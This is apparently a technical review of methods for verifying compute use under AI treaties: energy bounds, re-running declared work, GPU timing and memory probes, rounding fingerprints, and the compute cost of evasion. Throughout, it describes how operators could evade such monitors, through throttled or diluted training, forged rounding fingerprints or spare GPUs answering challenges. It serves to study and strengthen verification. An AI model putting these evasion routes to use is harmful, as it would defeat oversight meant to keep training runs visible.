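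Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested what an operator could do in practice. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that performed the same declared work plus hidden int8 work. A run passed if its energy stayed within three standard deviations of the average for honest runs.

| Declared work, h | Hidden work that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

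At h = 0.216, the formula allows 0.72, and the schedule reached 0.41, a little over half of that bound. One reason is that the honest run used only 1.84 pJ per operation instead of 2.19, which left less energy for hidden work. Another is that real programs run below peak speed, so for h above about 0.24 the hidden work no longer fitted into the ten-second period. A better programmer might hide more, and Kimpson and colleagues present 0.41 as a lower limit on what the meter can miss. For an A100 whose declared format the verifier has checked, the worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

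An operator could hide far less useful work, such as training, than either figure suggests, unless it found a way to do that work with less energy. The 0.51 pJ per operation in the bound comes from multiplying matrices of zeros, which computes nothing useful. The hidden operations in the schedule took 0.54 pJ each, so they were probably just as useless. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model in int8, each operation took at least 2.5 pJ. At that rate, the energy that ran 0.41 of the GPU's capacity in the schedule would run only about 0.09.

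### Re-running the declared work

The bound assumes that the declared work ran. If the operator skipped declared work, the energy allowed for it could also power hidden computation. A meter cannot detect this, but the verifier can re-run some of the declared work on its own hardware and check that the results match.

Rounding complicates the comparison. A GPU rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the GPU, software version and batch size. A verifier that tolerates small mismatches leaves the operator some room to change the computation without being caught.

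*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of these differences are predictable. Standard inference software produced results identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same: the GPU model, the model's weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each forward pass. The exceptions were some models with compressed integer weights, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

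The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models, including the A100 and H100, on an ordinary processor. In one test on the attention part of a small language model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values.

Rounding can even help the verifier, because adding an undeclared text to a batch changes the batch size, which often changes the rounding of the declared answers. But when the GPU read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the results were the same for every batch size. Some developers also use software designed to give the same result regardless of batch size, which removes the clue. Cankaya points out that an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

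Re-running a random sample is enough to catch widespread misreporting. If one record in a thousand is false, the chance that 3,200 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya puts the compute for these checks at about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the daily compute behind OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Three server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but the overhead of imitating a GPU raises that to at least 30 processors.

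So far this works only for inference. In training, some common programs for the backward pass add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose versions that use a predictable one.

Sampling also catches only false records, so it misses hidden computation that appears in no record. A matching result does not show where or when the operator computed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would address part of this problem by recording a time-stamped cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier could later pick any fingerprint and ask for the computation behind it to be re-run in a secure facility. The operator could not substitute other data without changing the fingerprint.

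The device is only a design. It is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the building over the network unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. An operator might still carry a trained model out on a disk, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone also monitors the building.

Energy accounting is supposed to limit the amount of unrecorded work. Baker and colleagues list predicting how much power a declared workload should draw as an open problem. The verifier could instead re-run the work and measure its energy use, but this requires a real GPU of the same kind, running in the same conditions, because an ordinary processor that imitates a GPU's rounding cannot reproduce its energy use.

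### From 1.16 to 0.059

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far each further check or assumption would lower the bound. Each row of the table also includes the conditions from all the rows above it.

| Added condition | What it changes | β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | Declared work takes 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes the clock and data location | Not calculated | – |
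| The verifier re-runs the declared work | The range shrinks to about 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles part of a real language model | The cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The GPU is never cold during the measurement | The overhead range shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

When the verifier re-runs the declared work, it uses the same values as the operator and measures the energy used. The operator can then no longer pass off low-energy declared work as high-energy work. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the two parties' GPUs. Measurements on three further A100s agreed with the original ones to within 2–3%, so Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ. If the verifier had to use a different kind of hardware and the gap were 0.2 pJ, the bound on hidden computation would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

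This step requires the verifier to know the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the operator could run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did, and the uncertain factor of 1.5 would apply again. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would then stay near 1, so re-running the work would gain the verifier almost nothing. The GPU could report its clock speed in a form that the operator cannot alter, the data centre could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock frequency from the chip's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use. So only the row for the bare meter with a format check describes what a verifier could do now, and even for that row no one has measured the voltage effect.

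The largest relative fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the operator rather than a new measurement of its GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, in int8 on real text. Each operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the length and shape of the input. They then assumed that hidden work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation, the lower end of the uncertainty range.

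They do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy, and their own matrix tests suggest that some takes less. Multiplying fp16 matrices took at most 2.19 pJ per operation, even with dense random values and a share of the idle power included. Without that share, the figure would be about 1.8 pJ. Training consists largely of such multiplications, so a well-written fp16 training program might come close to 1.8 pJ. With r_hidden at that value and γ at 1, the bound would be about 0.10 instead of 0.071. This is a modest difference, but it means the last two rows are not firm limits.

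The final step, from 0.071 to 0.059, excludes the overhead of a cold GPU, since a GPU that computes throughout the measurement cannot be cold. About 70% of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly would lower the bound to 0.030.

An outside meter would probably do worse than the GPU's own energy counter, which Kimpson and colleagues used. A real verifier would use a meter on the supply, which also picks up losses in the power supply and perhaps the cooling. If this widened the overhead range from 31.3 W to 100 W per GPU, the bound would rise from 0.059 to about 0.15. The same change would raise the worst case for a bare meter from 1.12 to about 1.34. Better measurement of overhead is therefore most valuable once the other uncertainties are small.

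### A small fraction of a large data centre

Even 0.059 may be too much if the operator has many GPUs. On one A100, it amounts to about 18 trillion hidden operations per second. With 10,000 A100s, an operator could accumulate 10²² hidden operations in 15 hours and 10²⁴ in about 63 days. The draft treaty described earlier would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. At 1.16, the operator would reach 10²⁴ in about three days.

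These are rough upper limits. They count hardware operations, including integer ones, and a training run wastes some of these. Kimpson and colleagues also give no bound for a whole data centre, where the operator can distribute the declared work unevenly and where GPUs share power supplies and cooling. But any such calculation will have the same basic problem. β is a fraction of capacity and the treaty's limits are fixed numbers, so the fraction that a verifier can safely miss shrinks as the data centre grows.

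The energy reading alone does not rule out a training run spread over 10,000 GPUs at 6% of each one's capacity, but other constraints might still stop the operator. All the GPUs would have to exchange gradients, and that traffic could show up in other measurements.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A more modest use of power readings is to estimate how many FLOP a training run took when everyone agrees that the GPUs were training. One researcher tried this on a workstation with two V100 GPUs, an older model that developers once used for frontier training. The estimator used the GPUs' power draw, the share of time their memory was active and the data they sent each other over NVLink.

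The researcher trained language models in 88 configurations, which differed mainly in model size, text length and batch size. Software counted the true number of FLOP. The researcher fitted the estimator on two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory and NVLink data | 15.1% |
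| Linear formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all the signals | 10.4% |

The 10.4% error is compatible with the bound of 1.16 because energy per operation could vary only a little in this experiment. All the runs used fp16, processed random text and kept the GPUs at least 80% busy, so the estimator could learn a typical energy per FLOP and apply it to similar runs. The 10.4% therefore describes an operator that isn't trying to cheat, whereas Kimpson and colleagues let the operator choose the format, the values and the amount of declared work to mislead the verifier.

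The researcher also tested five classes of evasion: splitting the run, throttling, unusual model shapes, larger batches and power limits. Each could use at most twice the normal GPU-hours. The strongest raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single configuration made the estimator underestimate the compute by 41%. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary runs but also the most vulnerable to evasion. Limiting the GPUs' power had almost no effect.

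Splitting the run did not affect the estimates, but it made the monitor count one run as four. That would matter if a legal threshold applied to each run separately. A verifier can avoid the problem by adding up all the training on a set of GPUs over several months, but this would also count unrelated small runs together.

If a GPU trains at half its peak speed, under-reporting by 41% conceals about 0.2 of its capacity. This is well below the 1.16 that a bare meter allows on an A100, but the two figures come from different GPUs and very different assumptions. The evader was supposed to have only general knowledge of the estimator, but the researcher played both sides and so knew more. None of the disguises changed the number format. The experiment did not check whether all the disguised settings could produce a useful model. All the readings came from the GPUs' own counters, which an operator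 might forge.

Going by this limited test, the most effective disguise would make a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP look like one of 10²⁴. To catch every such run above 10²⁴, a treaty verifier would have to investigate any run that appeared to exceed about 6 × 10²³, including honest ones.

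## Timing, memory and arithmetic tests on untrusted hardware

The methods described so far need at least one measurement that the verifier can trust, from the GPU's counters, a current probe or an outside meter. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues studied what a verifier can learn without any of these. In their hardest case, the operator may have modified both the server and the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU a task and uses the verifier's own clock to time the answer.

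Suppose an operator says that a GPU is idle, and the verifier sends it a task that an idle GPU of that type finishes in two seconds. If the GPU is secretly running a model, the task has to share the arithmetic units and memory with that model, so the answer comes late. The operator can invent a counter reading, but an invented answer would fail the verifier's check.

The task has to be new each time, because an operator that knows the input in advance can also compute the answer in advance (Yesmukhanov and Tlessova, 2026, *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency*). Their protocol ties each task to an unpredictable public value and logs when the value was published and when the answer arrived. Even then, a prompt answer is evidence of recent work only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's best hardware could be.

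Monfared and colleagues designed four probes that load different parts of the chip. They ran the probes on a T4 (a small, older GPU) and an H100, both alone and alongside language model inference.

| Probe | What it loads | GPU | Time alone | Time beside a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-hard puzzle | Memory and general-purpose cores | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3–51.6 s |
| Verifiable delay function | General-purpose cores | T4 | 5.1 s | Up to 9.3 s |
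| Matrix puzzle | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | H100 | 2.26 s | Up to 4.69 s |
| Residency test | GPU memory | H100 | Baseline | Over 0.35 s later if the test data has left GPU memory |

### A search that fills memory

For the memory-hard puzzle, the verifier sends the GPU a random number and a target. The GPU combines the random number with a guess and runs the result through a hash function, repeating this with new guesses until an output falls below the target. The hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so guessing is the only way to find a solution. The hash function here, Argon2id, needs 1 MB of working memory per guess, so thousands of simultaneous guesses tie up much of the GPU's memory. To check the solution, the verifier only has to repeat the successful guess.

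If the GPU makes R guesses a second and each succeeds with probability p, the average solving time is 1/(Rp) seconds. Individual times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, so a busy GPU will often solve a puzzle faster than an idle one by chance. Monfared and colleagues recommend combining at least 20 puzzles.

In the reported timings, an idle T4 averaged 19.0 seconds per puzzle. It would solve 20 puzzles in about 380 seconds on average, and in under 530 seconds 95% of the time. If the verifier set a limit of 530 seconds, a T4 also running a model with 7 billion weights, and averaging 51.6 seconds per puzzle, would pass only about 0.5% of the time. With a model of 1.1 billion weights, the T4 averaged 33.3 seconds per puzzle and would pass about 18% of the time.

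### A chain of squarings

A verifiable delay function (VDF) consists of steps that each need the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed it up. The GPU starts with a number g, squares it T times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by a large number N. The result is

y = g^(2^T) mod N.

In the test with language models, T was 2²⁰, so each chain had about a million squarings. The GPU ran many chains in parallel to keep its cores busy.

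The verifier can check the result without repeating the squarings. A hash of the puzzle determines a prime number q, and the GPU also returns

π = g^⌊2^T/q⌋ mod N,

where ⌊2^T/q⌋ is the quotient without its remainder r. The verifier then confirms that π^q × g^r gives y. With T = 5 and q = 5, for instance, 2⁵ = 32 = 5 × 6 + 2, so π is g⁶, and π⁵ × g² = g³². Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip most of the squarings, so the operator must not learn them.

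The probe's solving times vary far less than the puzzle's, so the verifier needs fewer samples. But the probe mainly detects work on the general-purpose cores, and a program that relies on the tensor cores may slow the probe less.

### Multiplying large matrices

The matrix puzzle is meant to test the tensor cores. The GPU derives two matrices from the verifier's random number, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash doesn't meet the target, it derives two new matrices and tries again. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, each attempt takes 2 × 32,768³, or about 7 × 10¹³, operations.

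The verifier checks a product C = AB with Freivalds' algorithm. It picks a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C is wrong, each comparison with a new v exposes the error at least half the time, so five comparisons miss it at most once in 32. The five comparisons together take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. Because GPUs round their results, the verifier has to accept small mismatches or use whole-number arithmetic.

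At four bytes per number, the product takes up 4.3 GB, so sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 34 seconds, far longer than solving the puzzle. The GPU could first send a short hash of the product, which would end the timed part of the test, and send the product itself later.

### Is the data still in GPU memory?

For the residency test, the verifier first fills 60 GB of an H100's memory, typically 80 GB, with random data. At an unpredictable moment in the next two minutes it sends a new random number, and the GPU has to run Argon2id on that number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the data has to come back over a slower connection, which takes about

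ΔT ≈ S / B,

where S is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth of the connection. In 550 measurements, Monfared and colleagues found a gap of more than 350 milliseconds between data in GPU memory and data in main memory.

By this formula, an operator that moved only a tenth of the data would cause a gap of perhaps 35 milliseconds, which ordinary variation on a long-distance network could hide. In an experiment, a model with 72 billion weights did not fit beside the test data and forced some of it out, which delayed the answer. A model that fits in the remaining 20 GB or so displaces none of it. The test therefore limits how much memory a hidden job can use, but not how much arithmetic it can do.

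The verifier also has to work out the correct answer. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) explains that Argon2 has no quick way to check an answer, so the verifier must keep its own copy of the data and repeat the calculation.

In a ten-minute comparison, the three computing probes ran continuously, raised the GPU's power draw and noticeably slowed a permitted language model. The residency test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it occupied 60 GB of memory that the model couldn't use during the test. The computing probes therefore suit GPUs whose operator declares spare capacity, and the residency test suits GPUs that run only small models.

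Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds for these probes or measure their detection and false-alarm rates. They used only inference as the competing workload, so the delay that training would cause is unknown.

### Answering for a busy GPU

An operator without a free GPU can still pass a test by having another machine answer it. Network delay does little to prevent this, because a message can cross an ocean and return in a fraction of a second, while the computing probes take seconds.

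Monfared and colleagues accept that an identical GPU elsewhere could solve their puzzles, and aim to make other hardware too slow. They argue that CPUs and special-purpose chips would struggle, but they report no timings for either. *PoSME* (2026), which proposes a related memory test, gives some reason for doubt. It notes that nothing limits how much faster a special-purpose chip could compute a verifiable delay function (VDF), and it puts GPUs at 14–19 times slower than CPUs when each memory access depends on the one before. That figure does not carry over directly, because thousands of simultaneous Argon2id guesses make better use of a GPU, but it shows that a memory-hard task does not automatically favour GPUs.

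If the test runs continuously, an operator gains nothing by running it on a second, identical GPU instead of the declared one. Every hour of hidden training on the declared GPU would take up an hour on the second GPU, which could have done the training itself.

Occasional tests take less compute to fake. If each GPU received a matrix puzzle once a minute and each puzzle took 2.26 seconds, one spare H100 could answer for up to about 26 others in turn. The verifier can prevent this by challenging all the GPUs at once. A hidden job could also pause during each puzzle, losing only about 4% of its time. The residency test is harder to evade by pausing because a paused job still occupies memory, and moving it out takes time.

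### Wiping everything at once

*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, extends the memory test to the whole machine. The operator must overwrite nearly all memory and storage with data the verifier can predict. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to recompute them. If the answers are right, the machine must have stored the data, leaving almost no room for anything else.

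The machine generates the data itself from a short random key, because sending the data would take hours for a full rack. Each value is a hash of earlier values, arranged so that recomputing a deleted value takes at least γ hashes. The machine can compute q hashes before the deadline, and the test is secure if q is smaller than γ. Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes a second on the processor it used. With a deadline of one millisecond, q is 40,900, so Amodo Design set γ to 65,536, the next power of two.

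A more distant verifier has to allow more time. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, q would be about 4.1 million and γ would have to be 2²² instead of 2¹⁶. By Amodo Design's approximate rule, the number of hashes grows with the square of the exponent of γ, so the wipe would take (22/16)² ≈ 1.9 times as long.

Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping a GB200 compute tray would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. It expects less than 1 GiB to escape the wipe. At 16 bytes per weight, 1 GiB could hold the training state of a model with about 67 million weights, which is far too small to matter to a treaty.

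A wipe would therefore destroy a large hidden training run, unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere. One millisecond is long enough to fetch data from a neighbouring machine, so the verifier has to wipe all connected machines at once, including network switches. The firm does not yet have a method for wiping switches.

### Which program is it?

A late answer shows that another program was using the GPU, but not which one. Running both the VDF and the matrix puzzle can reveal whether the other program mainly uses general-purpose or tensor cores. That would help distinguish AI from some other work, but not training from inference, because both rely on tensor cores.

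*notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, explores a more ambitious test, in which the operator proves that a GPU is running a permitted model and little else. The verifier would fill the rest of the memory with its own data and check it so often that a hidden program would have no space or time to run. The version for arbitrary programs needs cryptography that would slow the computation enormously, and the note does not settle whether a CPU or disk could take over some of the work. Its author warns that it may contain major errors, and suggests a simpler arrangement of having American and Chinese technicians jointly set up the GPUs in Greenland. For GPUs that are supposed to be idle, the note recommends checking whether they are hot.

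An operator may also want to prove that a GPU was busy, to explain the power it used. Scher and Thiergart note that cryptocurrency mining provides such proof, because each valid hash represents a known average number of attempts. With n valid hashes, the estimate of total attempts has a relative error of about 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 hashes. Faking the record takes as many attempts as the mining would have, although a special-purpose mining chip could make them with much less energy. For AI work, the verifier can re-run a sample, and rounding errors may reveal what type of chip produced the original result.

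### Rounding as a fingerprint

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit numbers. The exact value of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 is 0.002. An A100's tensor cores return 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0, because the two chips round at different points and rounding can drop the small numbers when they are added to large ones.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (*Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, 2024) used such differences to identify the GPU behind an online language model. They prompted each model for random words, collected the scores it gave to possible next words, and split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction. They trained a classifier on the patterns. In their white-box setting, the tester knows the model and can run it on every candidate chip. In the black-box setting, the classifier has to work on a model that was not in its training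 data.

| Test | Options | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known model: three NVIDIA GPUs, two number formats, three attention programs | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Known model on commercial-style serving software: two GPUs and several software settings | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Known model: chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Amazon, two number formats | 6 | 96.4% | 16.7% |
| Unknown model: number format only | 4 | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

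In the 18-way test, the classifier was right every time for one 16-bit format, bf16, and only 64–74% of the time for the other, fp16. Bf16 keeps fewer digits, so its larger rounding errors may be easier to recognise.

The black-box results are much weaker evidence. According to the abstract, they are up to three times better than chance, but the language-model tests ranged from slightly worse than guessing to about 2.4 times better. Those tests identified number formats, not GPU types. A treaty verifier that knew the declared model would be in the white-box setting.

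The method could not distinguish two similar GPUs, the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti, and it works only if the tester uses the same batch size as the operator. Zhang and colleagues add that random changes to the scores could hide the fingerprint with little extra work. That would help a company keep its hardware private, but a verifier that demands exact results would reject the changed scores.

A fingerprint also identifies only the type of GPU, not the individual device. Cankaya found that A100s at two cloud companies gave identical outputs. If an operator declares inference on H100s but the outputs show an A100's rounding, the verifier has evidence that the work ran elsewhere and the H100s were free for something else. If the work ran on undeclared H100s, the verifier can't tell from the outputs.

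### Imitating another chip's arithmetic

An operator could try to reproduce an H100's rounding errors on other hardware, and the knowledge needed to do this is public. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) released software models that match the tensor cores of several GPUs bit for bit. Badash and colleagues reproduced matrix multiplications from three GPU generations perfectly on a CPU.

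Beyond matrix multiplication, Cankaya's imitation of a whole language model had to match how the software divides large matrices, how the compiler combines operations, and how the chip approximates functions such as exponentials. For the exponential function alone, the imitation uses a 4 GB table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input.

The imitation is also slow. With the overhead Cankaya estimates, a fast server processor would perform only about 1.6 trillion useful operations a second. An operator would need roughly 300 of these processors to match one H100 running at half its peak speed. Imitation on other GPUs might be much faster, but nobody has published timings for it.

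If the verifier sets no deadline, the operator could imitate a few hundred answers even if each one is slow to compute. A fingerprint is therefore hard to forge only when the verifier demands large amounts of output or a quick reply.

Monfared and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of test. The GPU would run a fixed calculation, turn its rounding errors into a key, and use that key to scramble the data in the residency test, so a different type of GPU would give a wrong or late answer. They do not claim this is secure. If the calculation never changes, an operator could compute the key once on the right chip and copy it to any other. A new calculation for each challenge would prevent this, but the verifier would have to work out the correct rounding each time, either on a GPU of the same type or with an imitation like Cankaya's.

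## The compute cost of evasion in one unit

Studies of hidden training report the overhead of evasion in different units, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The most demanding disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp measured lowered training throughput by 69.3%, which means a GPU takes 226% more time to process the same text. The disguise that worked best in Kimpson and colleagues' study of facility power needed 93% more compute, which is a smaller overhead even though the reported percentage is larger.

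Kimpson and colleagues can cause this confusion when they cite Gargiulo and Kulp's losses of 28–69% as support for their own results. They report their own slowdowns as percentages of extra time, and in that unit the losses would be 39–226%.

### What the studies count as cost

Gargiulo and Kulp's throughput penalty is a percentage of lost speed. Kimpson and colleagues measured the same kind of slowdown as extra time per token,

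c = (tokens per second without the disguise / tokens per second with it) − 1.

A disguise that halves throughput has a penalty of 50% and a c of 100%.

Varying the work keeps the GPU at full speed but has a learning cost, the extra text needed to reach the same prediction error.

Other studies report how much work an operator can hide. The bound β gives this amount as a share of the GPU's capacity. An operator that can hide a tenth of its capacity needs ten times as many GPUs for a training run, or ten times as long, but the other nine tenths can still do declared work. In *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, the worst disguise misled the FLOP estimator for two V100s by 41%. Neither figure shows what the operator gave up to hide the work.

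Flexibility is the hardest loss to quantify. An operator that can hide only LoRA can adapt an existing model but can't train a new one without being detected. Gargiulo and Kulp mention this loss but don't measure it.

### From percentages to a multiplier

The compute multiplier is the compute needed for a training result with evasion, divided by the compute needed without it. At a throughput penalty of 28.1%, a GPU processes 71.9 tokens in the time it would otherwise take to process 100. It therefore needs 1/0.719 ≈ 1.39 times as long for the same text. A learning cost of 93% means 1.93 times as much text. For a disguise with a throughput penalty p and a learning cost ℓ, the multiplier is

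M = (1 + ℓ) / (1 − p).

"Compute" here means GPU time. Throttling a GPU makes a run take longer without changing its training FLOP, while a learning cost of 93% means 93% more training FLOP. The difference matters under laws with a FLOP threshold. A run that normally takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ if the operator throttled it, but would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ with a 93% learning cost.

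The table converts the published compute costs to a single unit. The first four rows come from Gargiulo and Kulp, and their detection rates are for a detector trained on examples of the other three disguises. The last four come from Kimpson and colleagues and use a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window.

| Evasion class | Compute multiplier | Detection rate | Hardware and scale | Baseline |
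|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructured optimizer update | 1.39–2.26 | 100% of recordings | One H200, models of about 4–20 billion weights | Full fine-tuning on the same number of tokens |
| Throttling | 1.64–1.72 | 100% of recordings | Same | Same |
| Dilution with inference | 1.93–2.28 | 99–100% of recordings | Same | Same |
| Diluted LoRA | 1.51–3.26 | 48–88% of recordings, or 98–100% with the dip rule | Same | Same |
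| Irregular timing | 2.59 | 76% of windows | Cost from one A100, detection from simulation | Regular training on the same number of tokens |
| Drifting cadence | 4.56 | At least 97% of windows | Same | Same |
| Varying work, first form | 3.67 | 45% of windows, all runs within a day | Cost from a model of 30 million weights on one A100, detection from simulation | Ordinary training to the same prediction error |
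| Varying work, second form | 1.93, or 1.81 after tuning | 27% of windows, 87% of runs within a day | Same | Same |

The detector caught the class of disguise with the lowest multiplier, 1.39, every time, so that figure does not measure the compute needed to hide. A disguise that uses more compute can also hide less. With irregular timing, a setting with a multiplier of 2.59 hid 24% of windows, while a stronger setting with a multiplier of 4.75 hid 12%. The ranges usually quoted, 28–69% and 93–267%, therefore include disguises that an informed operator would not choose.

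The multiplier also depends on the model. For diluted LoRA it was 3.26 on the smallest of the four models and 1.51 on the largest, and for the restructured update it fell from 2.26 to 1.39. The multiplier for throttling was about the same on all four. The largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, also has a different design from the others, using only 4 of its 32 groups of specialised weights for each token. Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of design.

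Rahman and Tajdari are not in the table because they did not measure compute multipliers, but two of their examples allow rough estimates. In one white-box disguise, the GPU trains 40% of the time, which implies a multiplier of about 2.5 if the remaining time has no other use. Another family of disguises adds 2 to 20 times as much inference as training. If these ratios refer to batches of equal size, and a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step, the multiplier would be between 1.7 and 7.7. Their detector identified that family 87.3% of the time with no examples of it in the training data.

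### A run of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose an operator wants to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It has 10,000 GPUs, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. The run takes

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days.

With a disguise, the operator can either accept a longer run or use more GPUs.

| Disguise | Multiplier | Days on 10,000 GPUs | GPUs needed to finish in 29 days |
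|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29 | 10,000 |
| Restructured update, lowest cost | 1.39 | 40 | 13,900 |
| Varying work, second form | 1.93 | 56 | 19,300 |
| Diluted LoRA, highest cost | 3.26 | 94 | 32,600 |
| Varying work, first form | 3.67 | 106 | 36,700 |

Electricity use also grows if the disguise keeps the GPUs busy. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100 in a working server draws about 1.6 kW, including cooling. At that rate, the ordinary run would use about 11 gigawatt-hours and the 106-day run about 41.

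These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts of the compute needed to hide such a run. The diluted LoRA row is the least realistic, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would normally train a new model, whereas LoRA adapts an existing one.

The throughput penalties are for a single GPU, which never had to wait for others. In a synchronized run of 10,000 GPUs, a delay on one holds up the rest. If each GPU independently had a 0.1% chance of a delay in any given step, almost every step would be late. A disguise that slows one GPU only slightly could therefore slow a large run much more, unless the operator coordinated it across all the GPUs. That coordination might create a new pattern that the facility's meter could record.

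The learning costs come from runs of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, some 140 million times smaller than the example. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether these costs hold at frontier scale. Their formula underestimated the cost of the first form of work variation. It gives multipliers of 1.53 to 2.84 for that form, depending on how noisy the gradients are.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) shows how much a multiplier can change with scale for a different kind of evasion. It models an operator that splits a training run across many small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. The paper multiplies the compute the operator performs by two factors. One accounts for the compute lost because the sites communicate infrequently. The other accounts for their limited memory, which forces the operator to train a smaller model on more text than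 is efficient. The result is the "quality-adjusted" compute, the amount a single data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

For two sites and a target of 10²⁴ FLOP, the factors are 0.80 and 0.98, so the multiplier is 1/(0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 1.3. For 34 sites and a target of 10²⁵ FLOP, they are 0.37 and 0.63, and the multiplier is about 4.3. A tenfold increase in the target more than tripled the multiplier. These losses come from slow connections and small memories rather than from disguising a signature, so they don't indicate how large the multipliers in the table should be. But they are a good reason not to extrapolate a multiplier from a model with 30 million weights to larger models.

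### Cover work that customers pay for

The multiplier counts all the time that a GPU does not spend on training as lost. This is roughly right for throttling, which only saves some electricity, but it can be quite wrong for disguises that mix training with inference, because the operator may be able to sell the inference.

Suppose all the lost throughput goes to cover work, and let v be the value of an hour of cover work as a fraction of what the GPU could otherwise have earned. For each hour of training, the GPU does p/(1 − p) hours of cover work, so the net multiplier is

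M_net = 1 + (1 − v) × p / (1 − p).

For the model with 8 billion weights, dilution with inference incurred a 54.9% penalty. The multiplier is 2.22 if the cover work is worthless, 1.61 if it is worth half as much as the best alternative, and 1 if it is worth as much.

A company that already serves customers could get close to a net multiplier of 1. For example, a company with 20,000 GPUs might use half to serve customers and half to train. If every GPU instead splits its time equally between the two, the company does the same amount of training and inference, minus the time lost in switching. The inference on each GPU now provides cover for the training, and the company had to run that inference anyway. A verifier could still notice that the company has twice as many GPUs as its traffic requires, but would need reliable records of that traffic.

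Kimpson's co-located runs resemble this arrangement, because the training used capacity that the declared inference left spare. Training was meant to take a quarter, half or three quarters of the GPU's time, and the even split was the hardest to detect. The multiplier for that run would be about 2 if the inference had no value, and could be close to 1 if customers wanted the inference. Kimpson did not measure throughput, so the loss from running both programs on one GPU is unknown.

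Cover work that is both convincing and valuable may be hard to find. The inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises consisted of forward passes that generated no answers, so no customer would have paid for it. Customers may send too few real requests at night to hide a run that has to continue around the clock. An operator could fill the gaps with invented requests, but that would lower v again.

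### Time under observation

A slower run gives the verifier more time to find it. If a run has a 1% chance of discovery each day, independently of other days, it has a 75% chance of going undiscovered for 29 days but only a 34% chance of going undiscovered for 106 days. A disguise with a multiplier of 3.67 therefore lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the daily chance of discovery by more than that factor.

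That is easy to achieve against a detector that would catch undisguised training within minutes. But hiding a run from a power meter doesn't hide it from informants or unannounced visits, and the longer run is more exposed to both. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting as countermeasures to distributed training, and all three also have more time to work against a slow run.

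Extra time helps a detector much less when its errors persist, as they did for nearly all the simulated runs that the facility meter missed for a full day. An operator with such a run could train for months without increasing the chance that the meter detects it.

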